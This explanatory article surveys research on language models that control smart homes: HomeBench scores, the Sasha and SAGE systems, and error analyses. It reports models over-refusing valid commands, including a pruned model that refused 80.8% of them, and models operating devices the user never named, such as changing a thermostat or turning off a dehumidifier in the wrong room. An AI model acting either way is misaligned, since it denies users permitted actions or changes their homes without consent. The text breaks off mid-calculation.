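# How reliably language models turn spoken requests into smart-home commands, and what they do when a request is unsupported

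## How does a language model turn a request into a device command?

A home assistant is software that takes a spoken or typed request and operates the lights, heating, locks and appliances of a home in response. Older assistants such as Google Assistant and Apple's Siri compare the request with templates written by developers. According to *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), this method works for "Turn on the living room lights at 6 p.m." but works poorly for "Make the living room bright after sunset". A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. It handles the sunset request much better because its training text connects brightness with lamps and sunset with a time in the evening. Since 2023, researchers have been building assistants that use such a model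 to interpret requests.

Unlike a template assistant, which can stop when it finds no match, a language model produces some output for practically every request, including requests for devices that the home does not have. Someone or something else must then check whether the output makes sense in that home.

### A home with four devices

Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026), in *Trail*, explain the problem with a home small enough to fit in a table. (Trail is their system for controlling devices without sending anything to the cloud.)

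| Room | Device | Attributes | Methods | Current values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | Light | Power, brightness (0–100) | turn_on, turn_off, set_brightness | On, 60 |
| Living room | Thermostat | Target temperature (16–30 °C) | set_temperature | 21 °C |
| Balcony | Light | Power, brightness (0–100) | turn_on, turn_off, set_brightness | On, 80 |
| Front door | Lock | Locked or unlocked | lock, unlock | Locked |

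The *home registry* is the list of rooms, devices, attributes and methods. An *attribute* is a property that software can read or set, such as brightness. A *method* is an operation that the device's software accepts, such as set_brightness. The last column holds the *home state*, which is the current value of every attribute. A *device call* is one complete command with its room, device, method and any value, such as `living_room.light.set_brightness(40)`. The assistant needs a fresh copy of both the registry and the state, because the registry changes when somebody adds a lamp and the state changes when somebody uses a switch.

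Even this small home accepts 223 different device calls if settings are limited to whole numbers: 103 for each light, 15 for the thermostat and two for the lock. The average US household owned 21 connected devices in 2025, according to Yu and colleagues. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a test set that Masood and colleagues later extended, simulates 100 homes with at least 47 devices each.

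### From speech to a dimmed lamp

When somebody says "dim the living room light to 40%", a speech recogniser, usually a separate program, turns the sound into text, and the language model works from that text. The HomeBench and Trail test sets start from written requests, so their scores don't reflect speech recognition errors.

Next, software assembles a prompt, the text that the model will continue. The model learned nothing about this particular home in training, so the prompt has to describe it. Masood and colleagues print their prompt in full. In it, they tell the model that it controls a smart home, list the four devices with the methods and ranges of each, add the current state, quote the request and ask for device calls in a fixed format. Li and colleagues do much the same for their larger homes, where the registry and state bring the prompt to more than 3,000 tokens (a token is a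 word or a piece of one).

The model then generates its output one token at a time. It has to match "living room light" to one of the two lights, "dim" to set_brightness, and "40%" to the value 40. It doesn't need the home state for this request, but it does for relative changes. "Dim it by 20%" means 40 only because the light is at 60 (in HomeBench, such percentages are points on the scale), and "2 degrees cooler" means 19 only because the thermostat is set to 21.

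The model replies in text, and a parser has to find the command in it. *Sasha* (King, Yu and colleagues, 2023) asked for replies in JSON, a common text format for structured data. When a reply did not parse, the software extracted the text between the outermost curly brackets and tried again. GPT-4 needed this step in about 1% of cases, and the smaller of two Llama 2 models in about 60%. Even with this step, 38% of the smaller Llama 2 model's replies never yielded valid JSON. Larger and newer models rarely format replies this badly, but small ones still do. Masood and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 3B, an open model small enough to run at home, put a colon where the device call needs a dot.

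Once the parser has a usable call, the home platform (Samsung SmartThings, for instance) translates it into a message to the lamp, using ordinary code rather than a language model. The lamp dims, the platform updates the home state, and the assistant tells the user that it worked. If the platform cannot match the call to a device, it returns an error code instead.

### How Matter describes a device

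Each platform has its own programming interface, so the same lamp could have a different interface in every home. Matter, an industry standard, gives devices from different makers a common description. In the Matter Handbook's *Device Data Model*, a device consists of nodes, the units that other equipment can address on the network. A node contains endpoints, each with its own set of features, so a power strip can have one endpoint per socket. An endpoint contains clusters, each of which groups one kind of functionality, such as switching on and off or controlling a level. Clusters contain attributes, commands (Matter's name for methods), and events, which record past changes.

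A device type, such as Dimmable Light or Door Lock, is a list of mandatory and optional clusters. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to simulate a home with 17 device types. Its dimmable light has an On/Off cluster and a Level Control cluster, while its plain light has only On/Off. People call both "the light", so you cannot tell from the name whether the device has the cluster needed for dimming. Two products of the same type may also differ, because some clusters are optional.

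Software can read this from the device. Every Matter device type includes a Descriptor cluster, which lists the clusters on an endpoint. A controller can read the Descriptor cluster on endpoint 0 to find all the other endpoints, then read the Descriptor cluster on each. Much of the registry can therefore come from the devices, but room names and nicknames such as "the reading lamp" come from the platform or the residents.

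Translating a simple device call into Matter requires converting values and putting commands in the right order. Brightness in SimuHome runs from 0 to 254, so 40% becomes 102 after rounding. An air conditioner has to be on before it will accept a fan speed. The Matter Handbook lists version 1.6, from June 2026, as the latest. According to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*, that release focuses on setup and coordination between platforms and adds no new device categories.

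### Slots, direct generation and agent loops

Developers divide the work between the model and ordinary code in different ways.

In *slot filling*, the model only labels the parts of the request: room = living room, device = light, attribute = brightness, value = 40. Code looks up the labels in the registry and builds the device call. Domux, a small open model from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, works this way. The output is short, and the model does not need each product's exact method names. However, the set of slots is fixed, so the model cannot represent a request that needs a slot outside it. The code also needs a rule for cases where "light" matches two registry entries.

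In *direct generation*, the model writes the complete device call, as in the walk-through above. This takes only one pass through the model, but the prompt must already contain everything the model needs, and the model can't check the home again.

An *agent loop* lets the model fetch what it needs. The model receives a list of tools, picks one, reads the result and picks the next. With the tools that Seo and colleagues provide, dimming the light could go as follows:

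1. `get_rooms` returns the rooms of the home.
2. `get_room_devices` returns the devices in the living room.
3. `get_device_structure` returns the light's endpoints, clusters, attributes and commands.
4. `execute_command` sends the new level to the light.
5. `finish` passes a sentence to the user.

Another tool, `ask_user`, lets the model ask the user a question. The prompt can start small because the model receives the registry piece by piece. If a command is rejected, the model gets an error message it can react to. But a single request now takes several passes through the model, and each can go wrong.

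Systems often combine methods. IoTGPT, the system of Yu and colleagues, first fetches the list of connected devices from SmartThings and has the model break the request into subtasks. The model then writes the commands for each subtask with some values left open, and a last stage fills those in from the user's known preferences. The device list comes first because a model asked to get a bedroom ready for sleep may otherwise propose adjusting the blinds in a home that has no smart blinds. Trail limits the model most, since the model writes no commands and only chooses from lists of rooms, devices and operations.

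### Sasha and SAGE

Two systems first released in 2023 introduced much of this. King and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin designed one of them, Sasha, to respond to commands like "make it cozy in here". Their first prototype used direct generation, in which a single prompt contained the command, a JSON description of the home, and an instruction to reply with either new device settings or a failure status. They tested it on 40 deliberately vague commands in three simulated homes, one of which had only lights, and 20 people rated GPT-4's plans.

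GPT-4 made some clever plans. When asked to help lower the power bill in the home with only lights, it planned to switch off the lights in any room without recent motion. Other plans were absurd, such as sending a command to the smart speaker when asked to stop cleaning after sunset in a home with no cleaning robot. Across all commands and homes, 16% of GPT-4's responses acted on some device even though the home had no relevant one. Of the seven kinds of failure the researchers identified, raters liked this one least, followed by inventing devices.

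King and colleagues explain that the model builds its plans from the names of rooms, devices and settings. If a smart plug is named `humidifier_plug`, for example, the model can use it when the air is dry. This is an advantage over systems with a fixed catalogue of devices, as they point out, but a careless name in the registry can mislead the model.

Sasha itself splits the job into five steps:

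- Clarifying: does the home have any device that could achieve the goal? If not, Sasha says so and lets the user explain.
- Filtering: which devices are relevant?
- Planning: what settings should they get?
- Execution: ordinary code sends the commands.
- Feedback: the user hears what happened and can ask for changes.

The clarifying step is meant to catch requests that no device in the home can meet. Without it, when a user in the home with only lights asked for coffee, the model switched on a lamp in the entry and explained that the brightness would prepare the user for the coffee. With the step, GPT-4 acted without a suitable device on 1% of all requests, down from 16%, but it refused 4%, up from zero, even though the home had a relevant device. That improvement is worth the extra refusals, but it could be smaller on new requests, because King and colleagues measured it on the same commands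 and homes in which they had first seen the problem.

In *SAGE*, Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues (2023) replaced the fixed order of steps with one of the first agent loops for the home, in which the model chooses the next step after every result. They had noticed that GPT-4 could roughly reproduce the public interfaces of platforms like SmartThings but not exact attribute names, and the full documentation for every device would not fit in a prompt. So SAGE makes a rough plan from short device descriptions, looks up the detailed documentation only for the capabilities in the plan, and then writes the request to the platform. If the platform rejects the request, SAGE returns the error text to the model.

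SAGE also adds ways of working out what the user meant. For "the light by the dresser", a second model compares the phrase with photographs the owner took when installing each device, and picks the closest match. Another tool asks the user a question aloud and transcribes the reply. The researchers found that this tool made the system over-cautious, and they had to word the prompt to stop it from asking repeatedly. For standing instructions ("turn the lights on when the TV goes off"), the model writes a short program that checks the condition every few seconds.

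With GPT-4, SAGE completed 75% of 50 difficult tasks, against about 30% for the two systems that Rivkin and colleagues compared it with. The gap is less informative than it looks because the rival systems had no access to the photographs or the user's history. One of them was also a version of Sasha without its clarifying and feedback steps, which Rivkin and colleagues removed because the test ran without a human. Li and colleagues, who reviewed earlier test sets, count no invalid instructions among SAGE's 50 tasks, so the 75% is almost no evidence of how SAGE handles requests that the home cannot carry out.

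### When the request does not fit the home

People misspeak, misremember which room has the smart bulb, or visit a home whose devices they do not know. The four-device home can show most of what can go wrong.

| Problem | Example | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Missing room | "Turn on the bedroom light" | Registry |
| Missing device | "Turn on the living room humidifier" | Registry |
| Missing attribute | "Make the living room light blue" | Registry: the light has no colour attribute |
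| Missing method | "Open the front door" | Registry: the lock can only lock and unlock |
| Value out of range | "Set the balcony light to 150%" | Registry: the range ends at 100 |
| Physical limit | "Make the balcony brighter", with its only light already at 100 | Registry and home state |
| Contradictory times | "It's 6 p.m., so turn on the light in five minutes, at 6:05", said at 7 p.m. | Clock |
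| Ambiguity | "Turn off the light" | Registry shows two lights; the user knows which |
| Mixed request | "Dim the living room light to 40% and close the blinds" | Each part needs its own check |

An *unsupported request* asks for a room, device, attribute, method or value the registry does not contain. Li and colleagues call this an invalid instruction, and in their tests the correct reply is the marker `error_input` in place of a device call. An *infeasible request* is any request the home cannot fulfil, including unsupported requests and those that run into physical limits or contradictory times.

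Physical limits and contradictory times are harder to spot because the device registry alone doesn't show them. In one example from Seo and colleagues, a user complains that the living room feels like a sauna while every cooling device is already running at its highest setting. In another, guests arrive at 6 p.m. and the user wants the washer and the dishwasher finished by 5:30, although at least one of them needs longer. The assistant has to check each machine's remaining time to detect the conflict. Whether a request is supported can also depend on the device's current state. "Two degrees warmer" is supported when the thermostat is at 21 °C but out of range when it is at 29 °C.

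An *ambiguous request* fits more than one device call. Masood and colleagues gave "turn off the light" to three sizes of Qwen2.5, and all three chose the living-room light. In the only full prompt they print, that light is already off and the balcony light is on. If the models saw the same state with this request, their command would have had no effect, and a person in the room would probably have guessed the balcony light. The correct response in the answer key is a refusal, which is safe, though the state does give a hint about which light was meant.

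Values can be ambiguous as well. For "make it a bit warmer" at 21 °C, the answer key gives 22, but the smallest Qwen model output 24 and Trail itself output 26. It is hard to call 24 a mistake in the way that 150% brightness is, so scores that count both simply as errors combine different problems. King and colleagues treat ambiguity as a scale, from commands that name the device and the action to ones like "help me wake up" that name neither.

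A *mixed request* combines commands that the home supports with commands that it does not. The assistant should carry out the supported commands and refuse the rest, so it cannot simply accept or reject the whole request. Mixed requests make up 23% of the HomeBench test set and contain about six commands on average. Most people would give far fewer commands at once, so these requests are best treated as a stress test.

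The table does not cover cases where the registry is incomplete or does not state what a device can do. The device may well support the request, but the assistant has no grounds for assuming so. Masood and colleagues count refusal as the correct answer here too.

### Why a missing device gives the model no warning

When a conventional program looks up a device that is not in its list, the lookup fails, and the program can branch on that failure. Text generation has no equivalent step. Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a complete output y₁…yₙ is the product

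P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Training raises the probability of continuations like those in the training data. The registry is part of the input text, x, and how much it shifts the probabilities depends on what the model has learned. The formula has no step that compares the finished output with the registry.

When the request is "turn on the bedroom AC" in the home with four devices, `bedroom.AC.on()` is a very natural continuation because it puts the request's words into the prompt's format. Qwen2.5 7B produced that string when Masood and colleagues tried it. The two smaller versions instead set the living-room thermostat to 24 and 26 °C. A platform would reject the bedroom call because the device doesn't exist, but it would carry out the thermostat calls because they are valid.

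It is also harder to establish that a device is missing than that it is present. One matching line in the prompt is enough to show that the balcony has a light, but showing that it has no heater requires checking every line, which in a HomeBench home means thousands of tokens. Li and colleagues blame this for much of the difficulty models have with invalid instructions.

A language model generates a refusal the same way it generates a command, so a refusal is one possible continuation among many that look like commands. The prompt in Masood and colleagues' demonstration never mentions refusal and asks for the calls and "nothing else". Its wrong answers therefore show what small models do when they aren't given the option to refuse, but not whether they can recognise a missing device. Giving a model that option helps but does not prevent all such errors. The prompt for King and colleagues'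 prototype specified a failure reply, yet on 16% of all requests GPT-4 still acted when it should have used that reply.

Software can use the model's probabilities to detect some of its uncertainty. Trail adds the option "none" to every list its model chooses from, and rejects the request when the chosen path as a whole scores too low. Without these measures, raw probabilities are a poor guide to whether a request is supported. A low score may mean that the device is missing or that several answers are acceptable. For example, given "a bit warmer", the model may split the probability between 22, 23 and 24 °C.

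## How often do models recognise a command that the home cannot carry out?

On HomeBench, the best model of early 2025 refused 88% of single commands that the home could not carry out, and several small models refused almost none. Li and colleagues built this test set because the earlier ones they reviewed contained only requests that the home could fulfil. At least five other research groups used it in 2026. Newer models do better on parts of it, but a model can score well on unsupported requests simply by refusing often.

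### The homes and the requests

The 100 homes are simulated. Li and colleagues programmed 15 types of device, including lights, air conditioners, curtains and a vacuum robot, and used simple rules to place them in 12 kinds of room. For example, a living room gets either an air conditioner or both a heater and a fan. All devices of a type share basic methods such as turn_on, but some also get extra methods at random, so two lights in the same home can accept different commands.

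The program that assigns devices to a room also lists the ones it left out, which makes unsupported requests easy to produce. The researchers wrote commands for devices missing from the room, or for methods missing from a device, as if they existed. GPT-3.5 then turned all the commands, supported and unsupported, into English sentences. For a request with several commands, it received a random selection and combined them into one sentence. Two hundred requests cost less than 50 cents, compared with about $25 for human writers, and the researchers judged the quality comparable. They checked a tenth of the requests in each home to see whether they were fluent and matched the underlying command.

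The 17,366 test requests fall into five classes:

| Class | Test requests | Commands per request (average) | What the model should output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid single | 6,187 | 1 | One device call |
| Unsupported single | 6,765 | 1 | One refusal |
| Valid multiple | 245 | 3.0 | A device call for each command |
| Unsupported multiple | 97 | 2.3 | A refusal for each command |
| Mixed | 4,072 | 6.2 | Device calls and refusals |

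Another 156,000 requests are available for training and tuning models.

### The refusal marker

The prompt describes the home and tells the model to use only the listed methods and to output `error_input` "when operating non-existent attributes and devices". This gives the model an approved way to refuse, which the small Qwen models in the four-device home lack. A correct answer includes one `error_input` for each unsupported command.

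Jin, Ni and colleagues (2026) adopt the same marker in *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution*. In their system, either the model or checking software can insert it.

The marker is the same whether a room or a colour setting is missing, so the score doesn't show whether the model refused for the right reason. Any other output counts as a failure, whether a platform would reject the command or carry it out on another device. So if a model refuses 88% of unsupported commands, the other 12% would not necessarily all operate the wrong device.

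### Exact match and F1

Li and colleagues report two scores. The stricter one, which they call success rate, is exact match:

exact match = requests with every device call and refusal correct ÷ all requests

The other is F1, which gives credit for parts of a request. It combines precision (P) and recall (R):

- P = correct commands in the output ÷ all commands in the output
- R = correct commands in the output ÷ all commands in the answer key
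- F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A refusal is scored as a command. Suppose a request contains three supported commands and two unsupported ones. The model gets the three device calls right and refuses one of the unsupported commands, but it responds to the other by switching on a lamp. Four of its five outputs are correct, and they cover four of the five required answers, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. Exact match is zero because one output is wrong.

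A model that refuses the wrong command can get F1 credit for a refusal that was expected for another command, because the scorer compares the two lists without regard to order and all refusals look alike. Exact match does not have this problem in mixed requests, because the device call for the wrongly refused command would be missing.

### The results from 2025

Li and colleagues tested 13 models twice, first with the prompt alone and then with four worked examples added. These are some of the exact-match scores, in per cent:

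| Model | Examples | Valid single | Unsupported single | Valid multiple | Unsupported multiple | Mixed | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 30.4 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Four | 67.0 | 14.1 | 37.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 30.0 |
| Gemma2-27B | Four | 79.4 | 11.1 | 48.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Four | 82.3 | 35.8 | 51.0 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4o | None | 46.7 | 79.1 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 48.1 |
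| GPT-4o | Four | 74.3 | 87.1 | 45.7 | 61.9 | 23.4 | 66.9 |
| o1-mini | Four | 75.4 | 86.8 | 53.4 | 79.2 | 32.3 | 69.5 |
| o3-mini | None | 27.6 | 45.4 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 27.7 |
| o3-mini | Four | 83.8 | 88.4 | 57.5 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 74.4 |

Some models handled valid commands well but often failed to refuse unsupported ones. When given examples, Gemma2-27B and Qwen2.5-72B handled about as many valid single commands as OpenAI's o3-mini, but they refused only 11% and 36% of the unsupported ones, respectively. You therefore can't tell how either model treats unsupported commands by trying only valid ones.

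The four worked examples raised o3-mini's overall score from 28% to 74%. They probably helped by showing the model what the answer should look like, since four examples are unlikely to have taught it much about homes.

The most quoted figure from HomeBench, GPT-4o's 0% on requests whose commands are all unsupported, looks like a formatting problem too. A model that recognised every one of these requests as impossible but answered each with a single `error_input` would score zero on exact match. Its precision would be 1, because every refusal is correct, and its recall would be 1 ÷ 2.3, or 0.43, which gives an F1 of about 61%. GPT-4o's F1 was 55%, so it most likely noticed that these requests were impossible and refused each whole sentence once. When given four examples, including a mixed request with two unsupported commands and two markers, GPT-4o reached 61.9%. Li and colleagues cite the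 0% in their abstract as a sign that the best models could not cope, but I would not use it as evidence that GPT-4o failed to recognise unsupported requests.

### Refusing too much

GPT-4o without examples refused 79% of unsupported single commands but carried out only 47% of the valid ones correctly. A model that often refuses will reject many unsupported commands without recognising that they are unsupported. Even with examples, GPT-4o refused 805 of the 6,187 valid single commands, or 13%, according to Li and colleagues' error counts.

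In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues at Amazon (2026) found an extreme case. They studied pruning, the removal of parts of a model so that it takes less computing power to run, and trained each pruned model on smart-home requests afterwards. After they removed half of the small model Qwen3-4B with one method, it withheld action on 99.9% of the unsupported requests in HomeBench, but it also refused 80.8% of the valid ones, up from 7.7% before pruning.

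A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false refusal rate. HomeBench's overall score can't replace the false refusal rate, because a program that answered `error_input` to everything would score 39%, the share of unsupported single commands in the test set. Ten of the 13 models scored lower than that without examples, and five still scored lower when given examples.

### Why long requests score so badly

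The best score on mixed requests, which combine supported and unsupported commands, was 38.5%. The better models scored low mostly because these requests are long, and less because they combine the two kinds of command.

If a request has n commands and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of getting them all right is pⁿ. Mixed requests contain 6.2 commands on average. F1 can stand in for p, since it equals the share of correct commands when the output has the right number of them. For o3-mini that share is 0.856:

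0.856^6.2 ≈ 0.38

The measured score was 38.5%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 0.790^6.2 ≈ 23%, and the measured score was 23.4%.

The formula fits other models less closely. It predicts 28% for o1-mini, which scored 32%, and 21% for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 28%. Errors may cluster, so that a model fails several times in one request and not at all in the next. Another likely reason is that the requests vary between two and ten commands, and the short ones raise the average more than the long ones lower it.

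o3-mini's score on mixed requests, 85.6%, lies between its scores on valid single commands (83.8%) and unsupported ones (88.4%). It handled each part of a mixed request about as well as it would have handled that part alone. This was not true of weaker models. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, got 82% of valid single commands right but had an F1 of only 48% on mixed requests, partly because it rarely refused unsupported commands.

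By the same calculation, a more typical request with two commands succeeds 73% of the time at 0.856 per command. To get 95% of the six-command requests completely right, a model would need to get about 99.2% of individual commands right. Exact match is harsh on a model that gets five commands out of six right, but a user whose front door was left unlocked would probably also count the request as a failure.

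### Problems with the benchmark

Counting the mixed class, 63% of the test requests contain at least one command that the home does not support. That share is unrealistically high, and it affects which model looks better. Overall, GPT-4o without examples (48.1%) beats Qwen2.5-72B with examples (44.6%). But if a household gave only single commands, 5% of them unsupported, GPT-4o without examples would get about 48% right and Qwen2.5-72B with examples about 80%. The 5% is an assumption for illustration, but any low figure produces the same reversal. It's better to compare the models on each class separately and ignore the overall score.

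The all-unsupported class has only 97 requests, so the 95% margin of error around GPT-4o's 61.9% is about ten percentage points in each direction. Some answers also seem to be missing, since o3-mini's 64.04% matches 57 out of 89 requests but no whole number out of 97.

Li and colleagues classify 668 of GPT-4o's 1,593 failures on valid single commands as formatting errors. In their example, the model wrote `set_mode("fan_only")`, but the answer key has no quotation marks. If all 668 commands were otherwise right, GPT-4o's score would rise from 74% to 85%. A real platform might well reject a badly formatted command, but a few lines of code can remove quotation marks, and there is no such fix for a model that misses a device. The prompt's first worked example also misspells the air conditioner as `air_conditione`, and the copy that Zhang and colleagues printed in 2026 still has the misspelling.

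The answer key also contains errors. Masood and colleagues found answers that called undefined operations or set values outside the allowed range. They dropped 1,310 of 15,476 requests (8.5%) from their adapted version of the test set because the answers were inconsistent. Some of those inconsistencies may have come from their own rewording, but if even half were in the original, they would affect comparisons between models whose scores differ by a few points.

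Results can also change from run to run. Zhang and colleagues ran one trained model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, three times with some randomness in its choice of words. It was right in some runs and wrong in others for 7% of the unsupported requests and 18% of the mixed requests.

Finally, HomeBench covers only part of what can go wrong. Its unsupported requests involve missing devices and missing capabilities. In the adapted version, about 62% of the unsupported single commands are for a device that the home lacks, and the rest are for something that an existing device cannot do. The benchmark includes few or no ambiguous requests or contradictory times, which take more than a search through a list to detect.

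### Scores from 2026

The models in the table above date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are history by now. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, tested newer ones in October 2026 with the official scorer, but only on requests with several commands that were either all valid or all unsupported. The table puts their exact-match scores next to the best two from 2025:

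| Model | Valid multiple (%) | Unsupported multiple (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, four examples (2025) | 57.5 | 64.0 |
| o1-mini, four examples (2025) | 53.4 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.1 | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.0 | 84.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 70.6 | 65.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 54.7 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 53.9 | 84.5 |

The best score on valid requests rose by almost 18 points, well outside the margin of error. On unsupported requests, the lead over o1-mini is about half a dozen requests, so there is no clear progress. Models that do well on one kind of request still do not always do well on the other. Qwen3.8-Max shares the top score for refusals but completes barely half of the valid requests, while GLM-5.3 is good at valid requests and mediocre at refusing. Su and colleagues do not say whether they gave these models worked examples. Examples made a large difference in 2025, so some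 of the differences between models may come from the prompt. Their own system, which uses a 9-billion-parameter model they trained on HomeBench, matched the best of the larger models on both kinds of request.

The best recent evidence on mixed requests comes from *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026), which reports F1 but not exact match on a sample of 250 requests. GPT-5-mini scored 86.2%, the open model gpt-oss-120b 86.7%, and a Grok 4 model from xAI 86.3%, or 89.9% after software optimised the prompt. The paper describes the 4,414 requests it sampled from as mixed, but that number is the total for all three classes of multi-command request, so a few of the requests were easier. Two older models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-72B, scored within about two points of their F1 on mixed requests in the 2025 test with examples, which suggests that the two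 tests' results are roughly comparable.

If so, these newer models are hardly better than o3-mini, whose F1 was 85.6%. With an average of 5.9 commands per request, the formula above gives an estimated exact match of about 41% for a score of 86.2%, and about 53% for 89.9%. GPT-5-mini is a small, cheap model by the standards of late 2026, and neither group tested the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the scores probably understate what the best models can do.

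Small models have improved much more. In November 2026, after removing faulty answers from the answer key, Masood and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B with the HomeBench prompt and no extra training. It got 78.8% of requests in the original wording right. Qwen2.5-7B, which is almost twice as large, got 30% right in 2025 when given examples. Removing the faulty answers accounts for only a small part of that gap.

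The original wording is very easy, however. HomeBench requests almost always name the room, the device, the operation and the value, as you would expect of sentences that started out as machine commands. Masood and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 rewrite most of the requests in more natural styles and left the answers as they were:

| Wording | Example | Qwen3.5-4B, exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
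| Original | "Set the brightness of the light in the kitchen to 20." | 78.8 |
| Colloquial, all details given | "Can you set the kitchen light to 20?" | 42.4 |
| Device not named | "Make the kitchen pretty dim, around 20." | 44.2 |
| Only the goal | "It is too bright in the kitchen." | 19.6 |

The model got 49.5% right across all four styles. The drop in the second row is the most worrying, because those requests still contain every detail and are just phrased the way people talk. The last row is harder to interpret. The researchers' instructions to GPT-5 give "It is too bright in the kitchen" as a rewording of a command to turn the light off, and the answer key accepts only that action. An assistant that dimmed the light instead would be marked wrong, even though most people would be happy with the result.

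## Why do models operate the wrong device or one that does not exist?

A benchmark counts every wrong output as a failure, but the effect in a home depends on the type of error. The platform rejects a call that uses a device, method or value the home doesn't have, so nothing happens. But it carries out a valid call that the user didn't want, usually without an error message.

Masood and colleagues got both kinds when they tried three sizes of Qwen2.5 in the home with four devices. All three sizes could dim the balcony light to 50%. They did worse on these requests:

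| Request | Correct output | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn on the bedroom AC" (there is none) | Refusal | Living-room thermostat to 24 °C | Living-room thermostat to 26 °C | `bedroom.AC.on()` |
| "Set the balcony light to 150%" | Refusal | Brightness 150 | Brightness 120, with a colon instead of a dot | Brightness 100 |
| Living-room light on at 40, and the room 2 degrees cooler (from 21 °C) | Brightness 40, thermostat to 19 °C | Light on, 20 °C | Light on, 18 °C | Light on, 19 °C |
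| "Good night, secure the front door" | `front_door.lock.lock()` | `lock(front_door)` | `front_door.lock()` | Unlock, then lock |

In the first row, the largest model made the least harmful mistake because its call can't be carried out, while the two smaller models would have heated a room the user hadn't mentioned. In the second row, only the 7B model's call could be carried out. Many users would be happy with the resulting light at full brightness, although the answer key requires a refusal.

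Masood and colleagues warn that all three answers to the last request could leave the front door unlocked. The two smaller models omit part of the device call, so the door stays as it was. The 7B model's two calls are both valid, and they leave the door locked if the platform runs them in order.

These are single outputs from small models of 2024, so they show which mistakes are possible but not how common each one is.

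### Forced grounding

Jin and colleagues use the term *forced grounding* for carrying out an unsupported request on some other device that does exist. Their example comes from the logs of SAGE, the agent loop described earlier, which they ran with Qwen2.5-7B in a HomeBench home. The request was "Set the intensity of the dehumidifiers to 0 in the store room", but there was no dehumidifier in the store room. SAGE's output was:

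`study_room.dehumidifiers.set_intensity(0)`

This call is valid, so a real platform would have stopped drying the study. A user thinking about the store room might not notice for days.

Models probably make these errors because both the user's request and the device registry in the prompt influence which device name they write. The request makes `store_room.dehumidifiers` likely because that name is the user's words in the required format. The registry makes `study_room.dehumidifiers` likely because the model can copy it from the prompt, and it differs from the user's wording only in the room's name. Writing the first name produces an impossible call, and writing the second produces forced grounding. This would also explain why the Qwen models disagreed about the bedroom air conditioner. The explanation is an inference from the outputs, because Jin and colleagues did not examine what happened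 inside the model.

Larger models make such mistakes too. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks to turn up the air purifier in a storage room that doesn't have one, and GPT-4o writes `store_room.airpurifiers.set_mode(high)`.

### What GPT-4o got wrong

Li and colleagues sorted the 5,757 HomeBench requests that GPT-4o failed when given four worked examples by kind of error. The shares for each kind add up to more than 100% because a request with several commands can contain several kinds of error.

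| Kind of error | Share of failed requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed context | 43.4% | Turning the volume down by 3 from 28 and getting 20 |
| Wrong format | 34.4% | Writing `"fan_only"` with quotation marks |
| Refusing a supported command | 27.9% | Refusing to set a bedroom light to 50% because it is off |

The label "missed context" means that the model overlooked something in the prompt. It covers both a wrong value and a missing device, so it describes the result more than the cause. All 873 failures on unsupported single commands have this label, whatever GPT-4o wrote instead of a refusal. The volume example is also faulty as printed, because the request is about the media player on the balcony but the answer key uses the one in the living room.

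Wrong format covers calls that are right in substance but that the scorer cannot match. In the strict sense, they are impossible calls.

The third kind is false refusal, which Li and colleagues call unfaithfulness. They think GPT-4o took the bedroom light's "off" state to mean that the light could not be operated. HomeBench has no rule that a light must be on before it can be operated, although SimuHome's air conditioner must be on for some settings.

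The mix of errors depends heavily on the type of request. When the user gave a single command that the home could carry out, most of GPT-4o's failures were false refusals or format errors. It missed context in only 120 cases, or 1.9% of all such commands, so it was much more likely to refuse than to operate the wrong device or set the wrong value. In mixed requests, missed context was the most common error and affected 44% of the failures. This is expected, because these requests also contain unsupported commands.

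### Refusing because the device is out of sight

Most of a HomeBench prompt is irrelevant to any one request, so Li and colleagues tried using a technique called retrieval to send the model only the relevant rooms. They split the device states and methods by room and converted each piece, along with the request, into a list of numbers intended to represent its meaning. Software then selected at least three pieces, choosing those most similar to the request.

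With the shorter prompt, a Qwen model got worse at valid commands and better at refusing unsupported ones. The researchers found that the text given to the model lacked the necessary device state for 74.5% of single-device requests and the methods for 76.0%. For requests involving several devices, the text contained none of the necessary states in 46% of cases and only some of them in another 47%.

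HomeBench has 12 kinds of room, so picking three at random would miss the right one 75% of the time. This retrieval method therefore seems to have worked about as well as chance. HomeBench requests almost always name the room, so a plain text search would probably have found it. The experiment is weak evidence against retrieval in general, but it clearly shows what a model does when the device is missing from its input.

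The model answered `error_input` when asked to set the balcony light to 50, although the balcony had a light. It gave the same answer when asked to pause a media player that the living room didn't have, and the scorer marked that answer correct.

A rough calculation shows how misleading this can be. With the full prompt and four examples, Qwen2.5-7B got 67.0% of valid single commands right and refused 14.1% of the unsupported ones. Suppose that the model refuses whenever the right room is missing, which happens 74.5% of the time, and otherwise performs as before:

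- valid commands: 0.255 × 67.0% ≈ 17%
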